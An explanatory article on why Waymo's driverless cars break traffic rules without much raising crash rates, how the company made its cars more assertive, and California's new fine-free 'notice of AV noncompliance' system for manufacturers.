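Most violations don't cause a crash. If a car broke a rule once every 100,000 miles, a fleet would commit 2,000 violations in 200 million miles. If one violation in 1,000 injured somebody, the fleet would have two more injury crashes, which would hardly affect its total. Popular Science cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of driverless cars running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or ignoring road closures. That many violations look alarming on video, but they are consistent with a low crash rate.

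The cars can also avoid so many ordinary crashes that a few new ones barely change the total. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 90 of them caused by drinking, tiredness or inattention. A fleet that prevents 85 of those 90, leaves the other ten unchanged and adds five of its own by breaking rules would have 20 crashes, 80% fewer than the human drivers. A quarter of those 20 would come from faults that the human drivers didn't have.

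An overall rate is also little help in judging rare situations. If one in 20 illegal passes of a school bus hit a child, there would still be a 36% chance that 20 passes in a row hurt nobody. The absence of injuries in Austin is therefore weak evidence that the passes were safe, and 200 million miles of good driving elsewhere add almost nothing to it.

The same software drives every car in a fleet, so a fault can recur wherever the same conditions do until the company fixes it, whereas the next driver probably won't repeat a distracted human's mistake. This makes a fleet's violations more conspicuous than a similar number by people, but also easier to correct. Waymo told CNN that it applies lessons across its whole fleet.

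### More assertive cars

Some rule-breaking may come from a deliberate change in driving style. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal and other newspapers reported that Waymo cars in San Francisco had begun changing lanes more boldly and hesitating less. Waymo confirmed that it had made the cars more assertive because overly passive ones were disrupting traffic.

That autumn, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. The public evidence doesn't establish a link between the two. The car may have missed a sign, or its map may have wrongly marked the turn as legal. Popular Science reports only that the officers told a company representative about a "glitch".

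It is equally unclear how Waymo made the cars bolder. Engineers could have given progress a larger reward, chosen more confident drivers as examples, loosened a safety check, or trained the Critic, the model that evaluates Waymo's driving, to score hesitation lower. These changes would produce similar behaviour at an ordinary junction but could produce very different behaviour in unusual situations, because a larger reward for progress applies everywhere, while new examples mainly affect situations like those they show.

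Popular Science describes at least 13 reported instances in which Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, after which the company temporarily took its cars off highways. The causes of these cases are also unclear. Roadworks make maps out of date and put cones and signs in unfamiliar places, so the errors could be caused by the map or by perception. They could also be caused by a planner trained on too few examples of closed lanes.

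### Tickets without fines

When the San Bruno officers stopped the car, they couldn't write a ticket because California law allowed them to cite only a human driver. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the incident and decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem or the violations continue, the department can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit.

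The notices carry no fine. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Popular Science that they are an indirect form of enforcement, without "money and points". Parking tickets do carry fines, because they go to whoever owns the car. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, totaling $65,065, or about $110 each.

A fine of a few hundred dollars would be trivial for a company of Waymo's size, but losing a permit would close its business in the state. The notices may therefore be a stronger deterrent than tickets, if the department is willing to act on them. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compares the system to pollution control, where a regulator tracks a power plant's violations and can suspend its permit.

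In effect, California applies two of the standards at once. An officer judges the car by the letter of the law and can issue a notice for any moving violation, such as driving 5 km/h over the limit. The department then has to decide how many notices a company can receive and still be considered safe. Raifman thinks the notices are useful mainly as a record, since police previously had no clear way to document a driverless car's violations. A notice can show that a car ran a red light, but the department has to investigate to learn whether the car failed to detect the light or detected it and drove on.
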